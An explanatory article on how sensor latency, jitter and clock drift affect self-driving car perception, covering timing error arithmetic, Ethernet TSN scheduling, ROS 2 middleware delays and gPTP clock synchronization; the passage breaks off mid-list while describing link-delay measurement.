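# Reliability of autonomous-vehicle perception under sensor latency, jitter and clock drift

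## Why the timing of sensor data matters to a self-driving car

A self-driving car senses the road mainly with cameras, radar and LiDAR, which measures distance with laser light. An onboard computer combines their measurements into one estimate of the car's surroundings and their motion, a step called sensor fusion. The computer needs to know when each measurement was taken, because the car and much of what surrounds it are moving. But the sensors take measurements at slightly different moments, and the data then spend varying amounts of time in cables, switches and queues before software uses them.

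Late sensor data can cause large perception errors. Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues (2025) found in *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* that delaying LiDAR data by a single frame cut one accuracy score for detecting cars by up to 88.5%.

### From capture to driving decision

When a LiDAR sensor measures a car ahead, its laser light reflects off the car's rear and returns to the sensor. The actual moment this happens is the capture time. The sensor, or a computer connected to it, then writes a timestamp on the data. Shahriar and colleagues distinguish these two times in their model of the pipeline because the timestamp is only an estimate of the capture time, made with a local clock. The two are equal only if that clock is right and the device stamps the data at the moment of capture.

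The data next cross the car's internal network to the fusion computer, which buffers the latest few messages from each sensor. A camera image and a LiDAR scan rarely have identical timestamps, so the software picks the scan with the timestamp closest to the image's and accepts the pair if the difference is within a set limit. This limit is the pairing tolerance, called "slop" in ROS 2, a widely used open-source framework for passing messages between robot programs. The software compares only timestamps and does not check whether the image and the scan show the same scene.

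A fusion model, usually a neural network, merges the accepted pair. Detection then draws a labeled three-dimensional box around each car, cyclist or pedestrian. Tracking links the boxes from successive moments into a path for each object, which also yields its speed. Planning uses those paths to predict where each object will be and to decide whether to brake or steer. No stage after the pairing rechecks when the sensor data was actually captured.

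A self-driving car's sensors run at different rates. *A Multi-Vehicle Dataset with Camera, LiDAR, and Radar Sensors* (Berthold, Forkel and Maehlisch, 2026) describes a research car whose cameras and LiDAR each deliver 10 measurements a second (10 Hz) and whose radar delivers about 18. The car also has a unit that delivers 100 a second by combining satellite positioning with an inertial sensor, which measures the car's acceleration and rotation. The truck in *TruckDrive* (2026) has cameras at 5 to 10 Hz, LiDAR at 10 Hz and radar at 20 Hz, while *DrivIng* (2026) recorded both camera and LiDAR at 20 Hz. Shahriar and colleagues give 30 to 60 Hz as typical for cameras and 10 to 20 Hz for LiDAR.

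A rotating LiDAR at 10 Hz takes 100 milliseconds (ms) to complete a scan, and a car travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) moves 3 m in that time. Because the points in a scan are measured at different moments, which time to assign to the whole scan is partly a convention. In *Robust sensor fusion against on-vehicle sensor staleness* (2025), Fan, Zuo and colleagues at the robotaxi company Zoox stamp each scan with the time of its last point and each image with the time its first row stops exposing. They also keep a separate time for every LiDAR point. Software can use these per-point times to correct for the car's own movement during the scan, provided it has measured that movement often enough. In *The Road Ahead in Autonomous Driving* (2026), Schwarzkopf, Immel and colleagues found that position estimates at 10 Hz were too infrequent to capture their car's fast pitching and rolling, so they switched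 to inertial data at 50 Hz.

Many recording vehicles also trigger each camera as the laser sweeps across that camera's field of view, which brings the two capture times close together. *4DLidarOpen* (2026) reports that the two times differ by at most 1.39 ms, compared with a range of −6 to 7 ms for the older Waymo Open dataset. A car moving at 30 m/s travels 21 cm in 7 ms.

### Latency, jitter, clock offset and clock drift

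Latency is the time from the capture of a measurement to its use at a named later point in the pipeline. The point must be named because a measurement that reaches the fusion computer in 40 ms still has to be processed before it can affect the brakes, so a car with that latency reacts more slowly than one whose measurements affect the brakes within 40 ms.

Jitter is the variation in latency, or in the interval between measurements, from one measurement to the next. *IP Packet Delay Variation Metric for IP Performance Metrics (IPPM)* (Demichelis and Chimento, 2002), an Internet standard, describes two common meanings of the word, a signal's variation against a clock and variation in delay, and avoids the term where possible. Both kinds of variation occur in a car. A camera set to 10 Hz may take its next image after 99 ms or 101 ms, and that image may then need 20 ms or 50 ms to arrive.

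Clock offset is the difference between two clocks at one moment. Clock drift is the growth of that offset because the clocks run at different rates, and it is measured in parts per million (one part per million is a microsecond gained or lost every second). *Framework for IP Performance Metrics* (Paxson, 1998) gives an example in which a drift of 100 parts per million produces an error of 60 ms in ten minutes. That document uses "skew" for this difference in rate and "drift" for changes in the rate.

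Two clocks can agree with each other and both be wrong about the time of day. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2021) point out in *The Matter of Time* that this does no harm to sensor fusion inside a single car, so long as all the sensors share the same timer. The error matters when cars exchange data with each other or with roadside equipment.

### An old picture and an inconsistent one

Staleness is the age of a measurement when software uses it. Misalignment is the difference between the capture times of two measurements that software combines as if they were simultaneous. If the fusion model receives an image and a LiDAR scan that are both 150 ms old, the data are stale but aligned, and both show objects where they were 150 ms ago. If the image is instead only 50 ms old, the data are fresher on average but misaligned by 100 ms, so a crossing cyclist is in one place in the image and in another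 in the LiDAR points.

Kuhse, Günzel and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Sets for Sensor Fusion Against Temporal Misalignment*, define the misalignment between two measurements as *t*₂ − *t*₁ − θ, where *t*₁ and *t*₂ are the times at which the sensors took them and θ is the interval the designer intended between them. Delaying both measurements by the same amount does not change the result, and subtracting θ keeps deliberate gaps from counting as error. Their example fuses two camera images, taken 100 ms apart, with one LiDAR scan. An earlier definition measured every sample against a single reference moment, and so assigned 50 ms of misalignment to a system that was working as designed. With a jitter of ±1 ms on each image, the figure became 51 ms, and a reader could not tell from it that only 1 ms was error.

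Fan and colleagues use "staleness" to mean the lag of one sensor behind the others, which is misalignment under the definitions above. They illustrate it with two stationary vehicles seen from a car driving at 30 mph. When the camera image is 0.2 s older than the LiDAR scan, the car has moved about 2.7 m in between, so the LiDAR points don't line up with the vehicles in the image.

Reducing the mismatch in time between two sensors' readings can increase the age of the data, and vice versa. A fusion computer that waits for a late image can pair it with the other sensor's reading from the same time, but every later processing step then works with older data.

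### How far a timing error moves an object

Two short formulas cover most cases. If an object and the car move relative to each other at speed *v*, a timing error τ displaces the object by

*v* × τ.

At 30 m/s and 100 ms that is 3 m. If the car is turning at a yaw rate ω (its rotation about the vertical axis, in radians per second), an object at range *d* shifts sideways by approximately

*d* × ω × τ.

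When a car is turning at 0.5 rad/s, a 50 ms timing error shifts the measured position of an object 50 m away by 1.25 m. This error grows with distance, so turning on a bend or at a junction can cause large errors in the positions of distant objects even at low speed.

In *The Syncline Model*, Jellum, Bryne and colleagues (2022) add the errors caused by the car's speed and rotation to get a worst case. They assume a speed of 30 m/s, a rotation of 17.3 degrees per second and objects 50 m away, which gives about 4.5 cm of error per millisecond. If the sensors are accurate to 0.1 m, the timing error overtakes the sensor error at roughly 2.2 ms, and beyond that point a better LiDAR does little to improve accuracy. They checked this deliberately simple model against simulations, not recordings from real vehicles.

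Their speed term uses the vehicle's own speed, which is right for a parked car or a lamp post. For moving traffic, the relative speed matters. A car ahead travelling at the same speed hardly shifts, while an oncoming car shifts by 6 m in 100 ms if both vehicles are travelling at 30 m/s.

Timing errors distort speed estimates as well as positions, because a tracker calculates speed by dividing the distance an object has moved by the time between two timestamps. Liu and colleagues describe a case in which the clocks of two roadside units disagreed by 849 ms, and a vehicle moving at 6.30 m/s was estimated at 2.34 m/s.

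### Why the remedies differ

A constant, known delay is easy to correct. If every LiDAR scan reaches the fusion computer 80 ms after capture, the software subtracts 80 ms from the arrival time to get the capture time. Liu and colleagues rely on this when they timestamp camera and radar data as the data enter the processor, because the delay before that point is short and steady enough to correct in software. The scan is still 80 ms old when it arrives, so the planner has to predict how the scene has changed since capture.

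A varying delay defeats this method, because no single number is right for every measurement. The *Interaction of Autonomous and Manually Controlled Vehicles Multiscenario Vehicle Interaction Dataset* (2024) contains satellite positions and vehicle data that a computer stamped on reception, after a latency of anywhere from 0 to 30 ms. Subtracting the midpoint, 15 ms, would still leave errors of up to 15 ms either way, or 45 cm at 30 m/s. What helps is a true timestamp on each measurement, made at capture. Then the delay can vary as it likes and the software can still work out how old each measurement is. Synchronized clocks alone do not make the data arrive together: Fan and colleagues stress that, even with clocks synchronized and cameras triggered in step with the LiDAR, processing and transmission delays vary and differ between sensors. (Where those delays arise is the subject of the next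 section.)

Even with accurate timestamps, software can't correct every timing error. It can use the car's measured motion to shift old LiDAR points to the time of an image, which works well for walls and parked cars but poorly for moving objects. Shifting the pixels of an old image is even harder.

A clock error is worse than either kind of delay because it corrupts the timestamps that the corrections depend on. Suppose the LiDAR's clock runs 100 ms ahead of the camera's. A scan captured 100 ms before an image then carries the same timestamp as the image, so the pairing software calculates a difference of zero and accepts the pair, which is misaligned by 3 m at 30 m/s. The clocks themselves have to be corrected. In *Building A Multi-Sensor Platform For Autonomous Driving Research*, Marques de Araujo, Mounier and colleagues (2026) warn that ROS by itself does not keep timestamps consistent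 across several computers, and that the disagreement can grow over long recordings. They set one computer's clock from satellite time and synchronized the others to it over the local network, which can keep clocks in agreement to about 1 ms.

### How researchers score detection and tracking

Intersection over union (IoU) measures how well a predicted box fits the true one. It is the area or volume the two boxes share divided by the total they cover together, so 1 is a perfect fit and 0 means no overlap. For a box of length *L* displaced lengthwise by *s*, it equals (*L* − *s*)/(*L* + *s*). Liu and colleagues use IoU to set timing limits for a car 4.09 m long. To keep IoU at 0.5 or above, the box can be displaced by at most a third of the car's length, which allows a timing error of 68 ms at 20 m/s and 34 ms at 40 m/s. The 3 m error described above reduces IoU to 0.15. The smaller turning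 error lowers it about as much because cars are narrow. A sideways shift of 1.25 m reduces IoU to 0.18 for a car 1.8 m wide.

Mean average precision (mAP) measures a detector's performance over a whole dataset. Precision is the share of reported boxes that match a real object, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector found. Accepting less confident detections usually raises recall and lowers precision. Average precision summarizes this trade-off as a single number, roughly the area under the precision-recall curve. It is calculated for each object class, and mAP is the mean of these values.

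Datasets differ in how they match a detected box to a real object. KITTI, one of the oldest driving benchmarks, uses box overlap (cvlibs, *Object Detection Evaluation*). *nuScenes* (2019) uses the distance between box centers on the ground and averages the results for four limits: 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 m (*Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation*, 2026). The same timing error can therefore cause a much larger measured loss on one dataset than on another. For example, an otherwise flawless detector that placed every box 3 m off would pass only the 4 m limit on nuScenes and score 25%. Under a rule that requires an overlap (IoU) of at least 0.5, it would score zero.

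For tracking, the usual score is multi-object tracking accuracy (MOTA). *HOTA* (2020) gives the formula:

MOTA = 1 − (misses + false positives + identity switches) / true objects,

with all counts summed over every frame. An identity switch occurs when the tracker swaps two objects, or loses one and picks it up again as new. A tracker that misses 10 of 100 true objects, reports 5 that do not exist and switches one identity scores 84%. The score can also fall below zero, as *Deep Learning in Video Multi-Object Tracking* (2019) notes, and timing errors are a good way to get there. A box displaced beyond the matching limit counts twice, once as a miss and once as a false positive, so a tracker that follows all 100 objects but puts every box too far off scores −100%. A displacement just inside the limit costs nothing.

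## Where delay and jitter arise between sensor and perception software

Delay begins while the sensor is still taking a measurement and grows as the data passes through the network, the software that carries messages between programs, and the neural network that interprets it. Moving data between programs can take longer than the computation itself. In *A Faster and More Reliable Middleware for Autonomous Driving Systems*, He and Shi (2025) measured an average delay of 522 ms from sensor data to driving decision on a full-size vehicle running Autoware, an open-source self-driving system. Moving data between programs took 369 ms of that.

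### Exposure, rolling shutter and the LiDAR sweep

A camera captures an image over a period of time. Every pixel collects light for the length of the exposure, and a rolling-shutter camera exposes the rows one after another, usually from top to bottom. If each of 1,080 rows starts its exposure 15 microseconds (µs) after the previous one, the bottom row starts 16 ms after the top one. A truck that filled the height of the image while crossing at 15 m/s would move 24 cm between the capture of its roof and the capture of its wheels.

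The interval between rows is fixed for a given camera setting, so software can calculate each row's time from its row number. Exposure time is harder to account for because the camera adjusts it to the light. If the timestamp marks the end of the exposure, as it does for the first row in the Zoox system described earlier, the middle of a 1 ms exposure in bright sun is 0.5 ms before the timestamp, while the middle of a 20 ms exposure in a tunnel is 10 ms before it. Software that ignores exposure time therefore has a timing error that changes with the light.

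A rotating LiDAR running at 10 Hz takes about 100 ms to complete a scan. *CATS-V2V* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) puts the resulting distortion at up to 2 m for a car travelling at 72 km/h. The laser turns 3.6 degrees every millisecond, so it crosses a car 1.8 m wide and 20 m away in about 1.4 ms. Most objects therefore keep their shape, but a car in front and a car behind are measured up to 50 ms apart. At the seam where one turn ends and the next begins, however, neighbouring points are measured nearly 100 ms apart, so a vehicle passing through the seam at a relative speed of 10 m/s shows a 1 m step in its side.

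A later section covers how software corrects this skew for the car's own motion. Li and colleagues note that some existing datasets leave the skew uncorrected, partly because they lack a timestamp for each point or a precise record of the car's movement.

The sweep also adds latency. If the driver program waits for a complete turn before passing on the scan, the first point is already 100 ms old by then.

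### Processing before the data reach the perception software

Raw sensor signals need processing before a detector can use them. For example, a camera's pixel readings have to be converted into a color image, and a radar's echoes into distances and speeds. Some of this processing happens inside the sensor and some on the onboard computer.

*Sim-to-Real Transfer and Robustness Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Control with Integrated Perception* (2026) breaks down the delay from camera exposure onward on a robot boat that collects floating waste. The delay averaged about 250 ms, and roughly 70% of it was spent computing a glare-free image from the raw output of a polarization camera. The neural network that detected the waste took only part of the remainder. The figures do not transfer to cars, which do not normally carry such a camera, but they show that preparing an image can take longer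 than interpreting it. The delay did little harm to the steering because each image carried its exposure time, which let software combine each detection with the boat's position at that moment.

On the vehicle that He and Shi tested, the driver programs wrote the timestamp just before publishing the data, after exposure, readout, processing in the sensor and transfer over the cable. The timestamp didn't record how long these steps took, and subtracting a constant can't correct it if their durations vary. Li and colleagues avoided this problem on their two cars by modifying the driver programs to publish timestamps made in the sensor hardware.

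### How Ethernet frames queue in a switch

Ethernet carries data in frames of up to about 1,500 bytes, so a camera image is split across many frames. A typical switch receives each whole frame, reads its destination address and queues it at the port that leads there. The port sends one frame at a time. *SbDN* (2026) uses 12 µs for sending a 1,500-byte frame at 1 gigabit per second (Gb/s) and 1 µs for the switch's own processing. These two delays hardly change for frames of the same size, but the time a frame waits behind other frames varies.

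Suppose two cameras and a LiDAR each have their own 1 Gb/s link to a switch, and a single 1 Gb/s link connects the switch to the fusion computer. Every 50 ms, both cameras take a 1920 × 1200 pixel image and send it at one byte per pixel. Each image is 2.3 megabytes, or 1,536 Ethernet frames, and takes 18.4 ms to send over a link. Because the cameras start together, data reach the switch twice as fast as they can leave. After 18.4 ms, the switch has received both images but forwarded only the equivalent of one, so 1,536 Ethernet frames are waiting.

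A LiDAR frame that arrives when the queue of camera data is longest waits 18.4 ms. If it arrives 20 ms later, the queue is empty and it does not wait. The LiDAR sends frames throughout its sweep, so parts of the same scan are delayed by different amounts. A vehicle moving at 30 m/s travels 55 cm during the longest wait. The camera data keep the shared link busy only 74% of the time, so checking the average load would not reveal the problem. A switch with too little memory to hold the queue would drop frames instead of delaying them.

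*On the Effect of TSN Forwarding Mechanisms on Best-Effort Traffic* (2024) describes the same effect in a simulated driver-assistance and multimedia network. Every stream sent data at a fixed interval, but the intervals differed between streams, so camera and multimedia bursts sometimes coincided and sometimes alternated. The delay of ordinary traffic rose when the bursts coincided and fell when they alternated, which produced jitter.

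### Priorities, preemption and credit

Time-Sensitive Networking (TSN), the family of standards that adds shared time and bounded delay to Ethernet, provides several ways to control this wait. The simplest is priority. A TSN switch has up to eight queues at each port and serves the highest-priority queue first. If the LiDAR in the example has the highest priority, its frame no longer waits for 1,536 camera frames. It waits at most 12 µs for the camera frame the port is already sending, plus the time to send any LiDAR frames ahead of it.

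With frame preemption (802.1Qbu and 802.3br), the port interrupts a camera frame to send an urgent one, then resumes the camera frame where it stopped. According to *A Comprehensive Survey of Wireless Time-Sensitive Networking (TSN)* (2023), this reduces the urgent frame's wait at 1 Gb/s from about 12.5 µs to about 1 µs. Some wait remains because each piece of an interrupted frame must contain at least 64 bytes.

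Saving 11 µs matters little to a perception system with delays of hundreds of milliseconds. Preemption saves more time on slower links, and IEEE's *Time-Sensitive Networking for Automotive In-Vehicle Communications* lists automotive Ethernet speeds from 10 megabits per second (Mb/s) to 10 Gb/s. In an example from *The TSN Building Blocks in Linux* (2022), an oversized 9,000-byte frame blocks a 100 Mb/s link for 720 µs, holding up an urgent 64-byte message that takes only 5.12 µs to send.

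Priority protects one stream at the expense of everything below it. Credit-based shaping (802.1Qav) limits that expense by forcing a high-priority queue to pause. The engineer reserves a share of the link for the queue, and the port keeps a running credit for it. Häckel, Maile and colleagues (2025), in *Negotiating Strict Latency Limits for Dynamic Real-Time Services in Vehicular Time-Sensitive Networks*, set out the rules:

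- The queue may start a frame only while its credit is zero or above.
- Credit falls during sending, at the link speed minus the reserved rate.
- Credit rises at the reserved rate while a frame waits or while the credit is negative.
- An empty queue loses any positive credit.

Suppose the cameras in the example now have the higher priority, with 800 Mb/s reserved for them. Sending one 1,500-byte frame takes 12 µs and lowers the credit by 200 Mb/s × 12 µs = 2,400 bits. Recovering that credit at 800 Mb/s takes 3 µs, and the port may start a LiDAR frame during this pause. The LiDAR frame therefore waits tens of microseconds instead of up to 18.4 ms, but the cameras' two images now take 46 ms to get through instead of 37 ms. In the simulation in *On the Effect of TSN Forwarding Mechanisms on Best-Effort Traffic*, shaping similarly removed nearly all the jitter of ordinary traffic but raised the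 average delay above that of one of the unshaped alternatives.

Guaranteed delay limits for a shaped network are hard to calculate because all streams of one priority share the same reservation, so adding a stream can lengthen the delays of those already there. An earlier TSN standard specified a maximum delay of 2 ms across seven 100 Mb/s links, but Häckel and colleagues cite a published counterexample in which the delay exceeds that limit. In their comparison of reservation methods, the only one that produced valid limits throughout the vehicle network gave each queue a fixed delay budget and checked it with a mathematical worst-case analysis.

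### Time-aware gates

Time-aware gates (802.1Qbv) put traffic on a timetable instead of letting it compete for the link. Each queue has a gate, and a repeating list sets which gates are open at each moment. If only the LiDAR's gate is open when a LiDAR frame is due, the link is free for that frame. The list repeats after the shortest time that is a whole multiple of every sensor's sending interval. *SbDN* works through a simplified case with a 10 Hz LiDAR, a 20 Hz camera and a 100 Hz inertial sensor, where each measurement fits in one frame. The cycle lasts 100 ms and must fit 13 frames. Real images and scans can need thousands of frames each.

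To avoid starting a long camera frame just before the LiDAR's turn, the port leaves the link idle for up to the time it takes to send one frame, a gap called the guard band. *Time-Sensitive Networking (TSN) for Industrial Automation* (2023) notes that preemption shrinks the guard band from 1,522 bytes to 127, or from about 12 µs to 1 µs at 1 Gb/s.

Gates can give very low delay and jitter, but only if every frame arrives on schedule. *Impact of Packet Loss and Timing Errors on Scheduled Periodic Traffic* (Eppler, Lindner and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which two frames arrive in every cycle and the timetable has exactly two slots for them. When one extra frame takes the first slot, the frame that should have used it moves to the second, and the next frame has to wait for the following cycle. Since there is never a spare slot, one frame is always left in the queue, and this single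 fault makes every later frame late. In the paper's simulations, a single slightly late frame could cause losses on several links. Making the slots longer than necessary reduces the problem, as does leaving the high-priority gate open all the time. A switch can also use a separate TSN function to drop frames that arrive outside their planned window.

Gates require all devices to share one time, which gPTP (the subject of the next section) provides on a TSN network. They usually also require a schedule calculated in advance. Credit-based shaping requires neither, and Häckel and colleagues see a combination emerging in which fixed traffic uses a static schedule and changing traffic uses shaping. *Time-Sensitive Autonomous Architectures* (Ferraro, Palazzi and colleagues, 2023) describes a switch, installed in a self-driving Maserati Quattroporte, that supports both methods. IEEE's *P802.1DG*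 (2025) project page dates the publication of the automotive TSN profile, a common set of rules, to June 6, 2025.

### Middleware, scheduling and model inference

TSN has no control over data once they reach the computer, where a software layer called middleware carries messages between programs. In ROS 2, a program converts a LiDAR scan into a standard message. The middleware then turns the message into a string of bytes, copies it to the receiving program and rebuilds it there. This work grows with the size of the message. Programs could avoid it by running in a single process and sharing memory, but then a crash in one would crash the others too.

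Ishikawa-Aso and Kato (2025), in *ROS 2 Agnocast*, tested a way to share memory between separate processes. They replayed recorded data through Autoware's LiDAR preprocessing and changed only the connection that carries the largest scans. The average time for the whole preprocessing step fell from 64.5 to 54.5 ms, and the longest fell from 99.5 to 74.3 ms. A 10 Hz LiDAR produces a scan every 100 ms, so the original worst case would leave 0.5 ms before the next scan arrives.

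A delivered message still has to wait until the operating system gives the receiving program time on a processor. The middleware's background threads wait in the same way, and Ishikawa-Aso and Kato found that delivery times in standard ROS 2 became more variable as they loaded the processor up to 90%. Within each program, a ROS 2 component called the executor decides which piece of work runs next, and this order alone can greatly affect the delay. *Fixed-Priority and EDF Schedules for ROS2 Graphs on Uniprocessor* (2025) reports that changing the priority rules in a simulated version of Autoware brought the worst-case delay from the LiDARs to collision estimation below 25 ms, a 63% improvement on the default executor.

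Scheduling can affect delay in counterintuitive ways. *A Survey of Real-Time Support, Analysis, and Advancements in ROS 2* (2026) cites an experiment in which giving incoming messages priority over timers increased the total delay. *Scheduling Cause-Effect Chains without Timing Anomalies in End-to-End Latency* (2026) describes cases where one sequence of tasks responds more slowly because tasks elsewhere run faster. The faster tasks finish at different times, and this changes which task gets the processor next. An engineer who optimizes one program therefore can't assume that the timing of the rest of the system will stay the same.

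Running the neural network, known as model inference, adds both latency and jitter. *Toward the Right Analytical Model and System Software for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Yano and Azumi, 2026) explains that execution time depends strongly on the number of objects and the density of the LiDAR points, especially in the steps before and after the network. A crowded junction takes longer to process than an empty road. Other programs competing for the graphics processor and memory add variation unrelated to the scene. A later section covers the accuracy lost to slow inference.

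### Data age and reaction time in a chain of tasks

Many of these programs run on timers. In the Autoware configuration that Yano and Azumi describe, tracking runs on a 100 ms timer and control on a 30 ms timer, while other steps start when a message arrives. A timed task reads whatever its predecessor wrote last. If the predecessor runs more often than the task, it overwrites some results before the task reads them. If it runs less often, the task reuses results.

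Two quantities describe the delay through such a chain. Reaction time is the time from an event outside the car to the first output that reflects it. Data age is the time from the reading of a sensor value to the last moment at which an output still relies on it. Günzel, Teper and colleagues (2024), in *End-To-End Latency of Cause-Effect Chains*, give an example with three tasks, the first of which reads the sensor at times 0, 6 and 12. An event just after time 0 is not read until time 6, and the first output to reflect it appears at 17, so the reaction time is 17. The value read at 12 determines the output until a newer one replaces it at 29, so the data age is also 17. Günzel, Teper and colleagues (2023), in *On the Equivalence of Maximum Reaction Time and Maximum Data Age*, proved that the maximum reaction time and maximum data age are equal under almost any scheduling method, once data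 have passed through the whole chain for the first time.

Timers that don't line up create jitter even when every task runs on time. Suppose tracking writes a result at 0, 100, 200 and 300 ms, and control reads every 30 ms, starting at 5 ms. Control picks up the first three results at 5, 125 and 215 ms, after delays of 5, 25 and 15 ms. The pattern then repeats, so the delay varies by 20 ms. If the two tasks run on computers whose clocks drift apart, the 5 ms offset also shifts, and over time the delay can take any value from 0 to 30 ms.

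The waits also add up along the chain. If each task reads its input when it starts and writes its output when it finishes, the end-to-end latency is at most

(*T*₁ + *R*₁) + (*T*₂ + *R*₂) + … + (*T*ₙ + *R*ₙ),

where *T* is a task's period and *R* its worst-case response time, from the moment it is due to start until it finishes. Take a camera task with a period of 50 ms and a response time of 10 ms, a detection task with 100 and 80 ms, and a control task with 30 and 5 ms. Every task finishes well within its period, and the response times add up to only 95 ms. The limit for the chain is 275 ms. The additional 180 ms covers the case in which the event just misses the camera, the image just misses the detector and the detection just misses the controller.

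Starting each task when its input arrives removes most of this waiting, but a late message then delays every later task. Aligning the timers also works, provided the computers' clocks agree.

### Measured delays on a full-size vehicle

The vehicle used by He and Shi had a 64-beam LiDAR running at 10 Hz, seven cameras and a 32-core computer. They recorded the time at the boundaries between Autoware's modules during ten-minute runs. "Communication" in the table is the time from when a message is published to when it is delivered. The last two columns give the delays that 5% and 1% of the measurements exceeded.

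| Stage | Mean (ms) | Communication (ms) | Computing (ms) | 95th percentile (ms) | 99th percentile (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preprocessing | 90.8 | 75.9 | 14.9 | 127.4 | 158.0 |
| Localization | 31.0 | 12.1 | 18.8 | 66.8 | 91.0 |
| Perception | 280.9 | 168.9 | 112.0 | 396.2 | 521.3 |
| Planning | 119.2 | 112.5 | 6.7 | 198.4 | 266.6 |
| Total | 521.9 | 369.5 | 152.4 | 788.8 | 1,036.8 |

The computing column is the difference between the two columns before it. He and Shi write that communication in the perception stage took about as long as the detection and tracking algorithms. But by the averages in the table, communication took about 1.5 times as long as those algorithms, and in the planning stage it took almost 17 times as long as the planning itself.

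The "communication" time probably includes some waiting, because a message counts as delivered only when the receiving program gets it, and that program may have been busy or waiting for a processor. This may be why the figure is so much larger than the 10 ms that Ishikawa-Aso and Kato saved by removing the copying on one large connection.

The totals are sums of the four stages, although localization and perception run in parallel in the configuration that Yano and Azumi describe. Adding consecutive stages works for averages but generally not for percentiles, because the four stages are rarely all at their slowest at the same time. The true 99th percentile of the whole path is therefore probably below the summed 1,037 ms. However, the measurements leave out delays in the sensors and brakes. The first point of a LiDAR scan was already about 100 ms old when measurement began.

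He and Shi's replacement middleware, Sensor-in-Memory, keeps sensor data in shared memory in the format that the algorithms use, so nothing needs converting. It stores two frames per sensor. A new frame overwrites the older one, and a slow reader skips frames instead of working through a backlog. On a small embedded computer, the average time to deliver a camera image fell from 3.4 ms with Fast DDS, a common ROS 2 middleware, to 0.25 ms. But the operating system spent more time on scheduling in most of the tests, because the readers keep checking the memory for new data.

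He and Shi installed the new middleware only in the vehicle's localization module. Preprocessing and localization together had taken 122 ms on average, too long for a LiDAR that delivers a scan every 100 ms, and the module produced only 7.5 position estimates a second. With the middleware, the total fell below 100 ms and the rate rose to 9.5. For the other modules, they used the measured delay of each connection to calculate an average saving of 232 ms, which would reduce the path's delay from 522 to 290 ms and shorten the stopping distance at 40 mph (64 km/h) by 4.1 m. Nobody has yet driven the car in that configuration, so the 232 ms saving remains a projection.

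### Why the slowest results matter most

At 40 mph, a vehicle travels 5.0 m during the perception stage's average delay of 281 ms. A planner can compensate for this delay by predicting where everything will be 281 ms later. But one result in a hundred took longer than 521 ms, in which the vehicle travels 9.3 m, so a planner that assumes the average delay would be wrong by more than 4 m. At ten results a second, this happens about once every ten seconds.

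Reducing the mean delay does not necessarily make a vehicle easier to drive safely. A system that always takes 300 ms is easier to drive safely than one that usually takes 200 ms and occasionally 600 ms, although the second has the lower average. Slow results can also come one after another, because a program that overruns its period starts late on the next measurement. Maghsoumi and Fallah (2026), in *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap under Real-Time Constraints in Autonomous Racing*, argue that stability at high speed often depends on the worst delays, and that a controller may cope with growing latency up to some point and then fail abruptly. They offer no measurements of their own to support this, and a racing car has much less margin than a car in city traffic.

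Yano and Azumi consider absolute timing guarantees impractical on processors whose execution times vary this much, and a margin added to the longest time seen in testing may still fall short of the true worst case. One alternative is to state a time limit together with the probability of exceeding it, as *Probabilistic reaction time analysis* (2023) does for chains of tasks. The car then needs a plan for when the limit is exceeded, which in the Autoware configuration is an emergency stop. A second computer holds copies of the software needed to carry it out.

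## How the car's clocks are kept together and how they drift apart

Timestamps from two devices are comparable only if their clocks agree. Clocks drift apart when left alone, so the car's network has to keep distributing the time, usually with the generalized Precision Time Protocol (gPTP), defined in IEEE 802.1AS. A working gPTP network synchronizes clocks far more closely than perception needs. Large errors come from a few kinds of failure, some of which the affected device cannot detect.

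### Why quartz clocks drift

An electronic clock counts the vibrations of a small quartz crystal. The crystal's dimensions and cut set the frequency, and they vary slightly from one crystal to the next. Temperature also shifts the frequency, so the clocks in a LiDAR on a sunny roof and a computer in the boot run at slightly different rates, and the difference changes as they warm up. Ageing shifts the frequency more slowly, typically by a few parts per million a year, as stress in the crystal's mounting relaxes and material collects on its surface or leaves it.

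A common tolerance for clocks in Ethernet devices is ±100 parts per million. If a camera's clock runs 100 parts per million fast and a LiDAR's runs 100 slow, they drift apart by 0.2 ms every second. After 50 seconds without correction they differ by 10 ms, in which a car at 30 m/s travels 30 cm. After 500 seconds they differ by 100 ms, the duration of a whole LiDAR scan. In the worst case that Jellum and colleagues calculated, timing error overtook sensor error at 2.2 ms, a difference these two clocks would reach in 11 seconds.

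Some oscillators are far more stable than others. *EDGAR* (Karle, Betz and colleagues, 2023) describes a self-driving research van whose main clock, when fitted with an optional high-stability oscillator, drifts by about ±0.25 seconds a year, or 0.008 parts per million. A car can have one good clock and make its other devices follow it, instead of having a high-stability oscillator in every sensor.

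### Choosing the clock to follow

The grandmaster is the device whose clock the others follow, and in standard gPTP the devices can elect it. *Synchronization in Time-Sensitive Networking* (Rodrigues and Lv, 2022) explains that devices exchange Announce messages describing the quality of the best clock each has detected. Each switch compares the announcements arriving at its ports with the quality of its own clock. If its own clock is the best, the switch becomes the grandmaster. Otherwise it takes its time from the port with the best announcement and passes that time on through its other ports.

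AUTOSAR, a partnership of carmakers and suppliers that writes common software specifications, leaves out the election of a grandmaster clock. A car's devices and cables rarely change outside a workshop, so engineers can choose the grandmaster during design. Under AUTOSAR's *Time Synchronization Protocol Specification* (2024), devices ignore Announce messages.

The research van has a fixed arrangement of this kind, in which the main computer takes the time from the grandmaster and passes it through a switch to the sensors. The satellite positioning unit does not support the protocol, so Karle and colleagues connected it with a separate electrical signal that pulses once a second.

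### Carrying the time through the network

The grandmaster sends a Sync message and records exactly when it leaves. It then sends that time in a second message, called Follow_Up, because the exact departure time is not available until the Sync message is on its way. Some hardware can write the time into the Sync message as it leaves, which makes Follow_Up unnecessary. The receiving device uses its own clock to record when the Sync message arrives.

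If the message left at exactly 10 s and took 0.5 µs, the correct time on arrival was 10.0000005 s. The device's clock offset is the difference between its own reading and that time.

A Sync message may have to pass through several switches and wait in each for a varying time. A gPTP switch therefore stamps the message on arrival and again on departure. It adds the time in between, along with the delay of the link the message came in on, to a running total in the Follow_Up message called the correction field. The last device in the chain can then calculate

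grandmaster time on arrival = original departure time + correction field + delay of the last link.

The switch measures how long each message waits, so variation in the wait doesn't harm clock synchronization. Similarly, timestamping sensor data at capture allows the system to measure how long each reading was delayed, even when the delay varies.

### Measuring the link delay and the rate ratio

The formula above needs the delay of each link. Every device measures it periodically by exchanging messages with its neighbour, which yields four timestamps:

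- *t*₁, when the device sends a request, by its own clock
- *t*₂, when the neighbour receives the request, by the neighbour's clock
- *t*₃, when the neighbour sends a response, by the neighbour's clock
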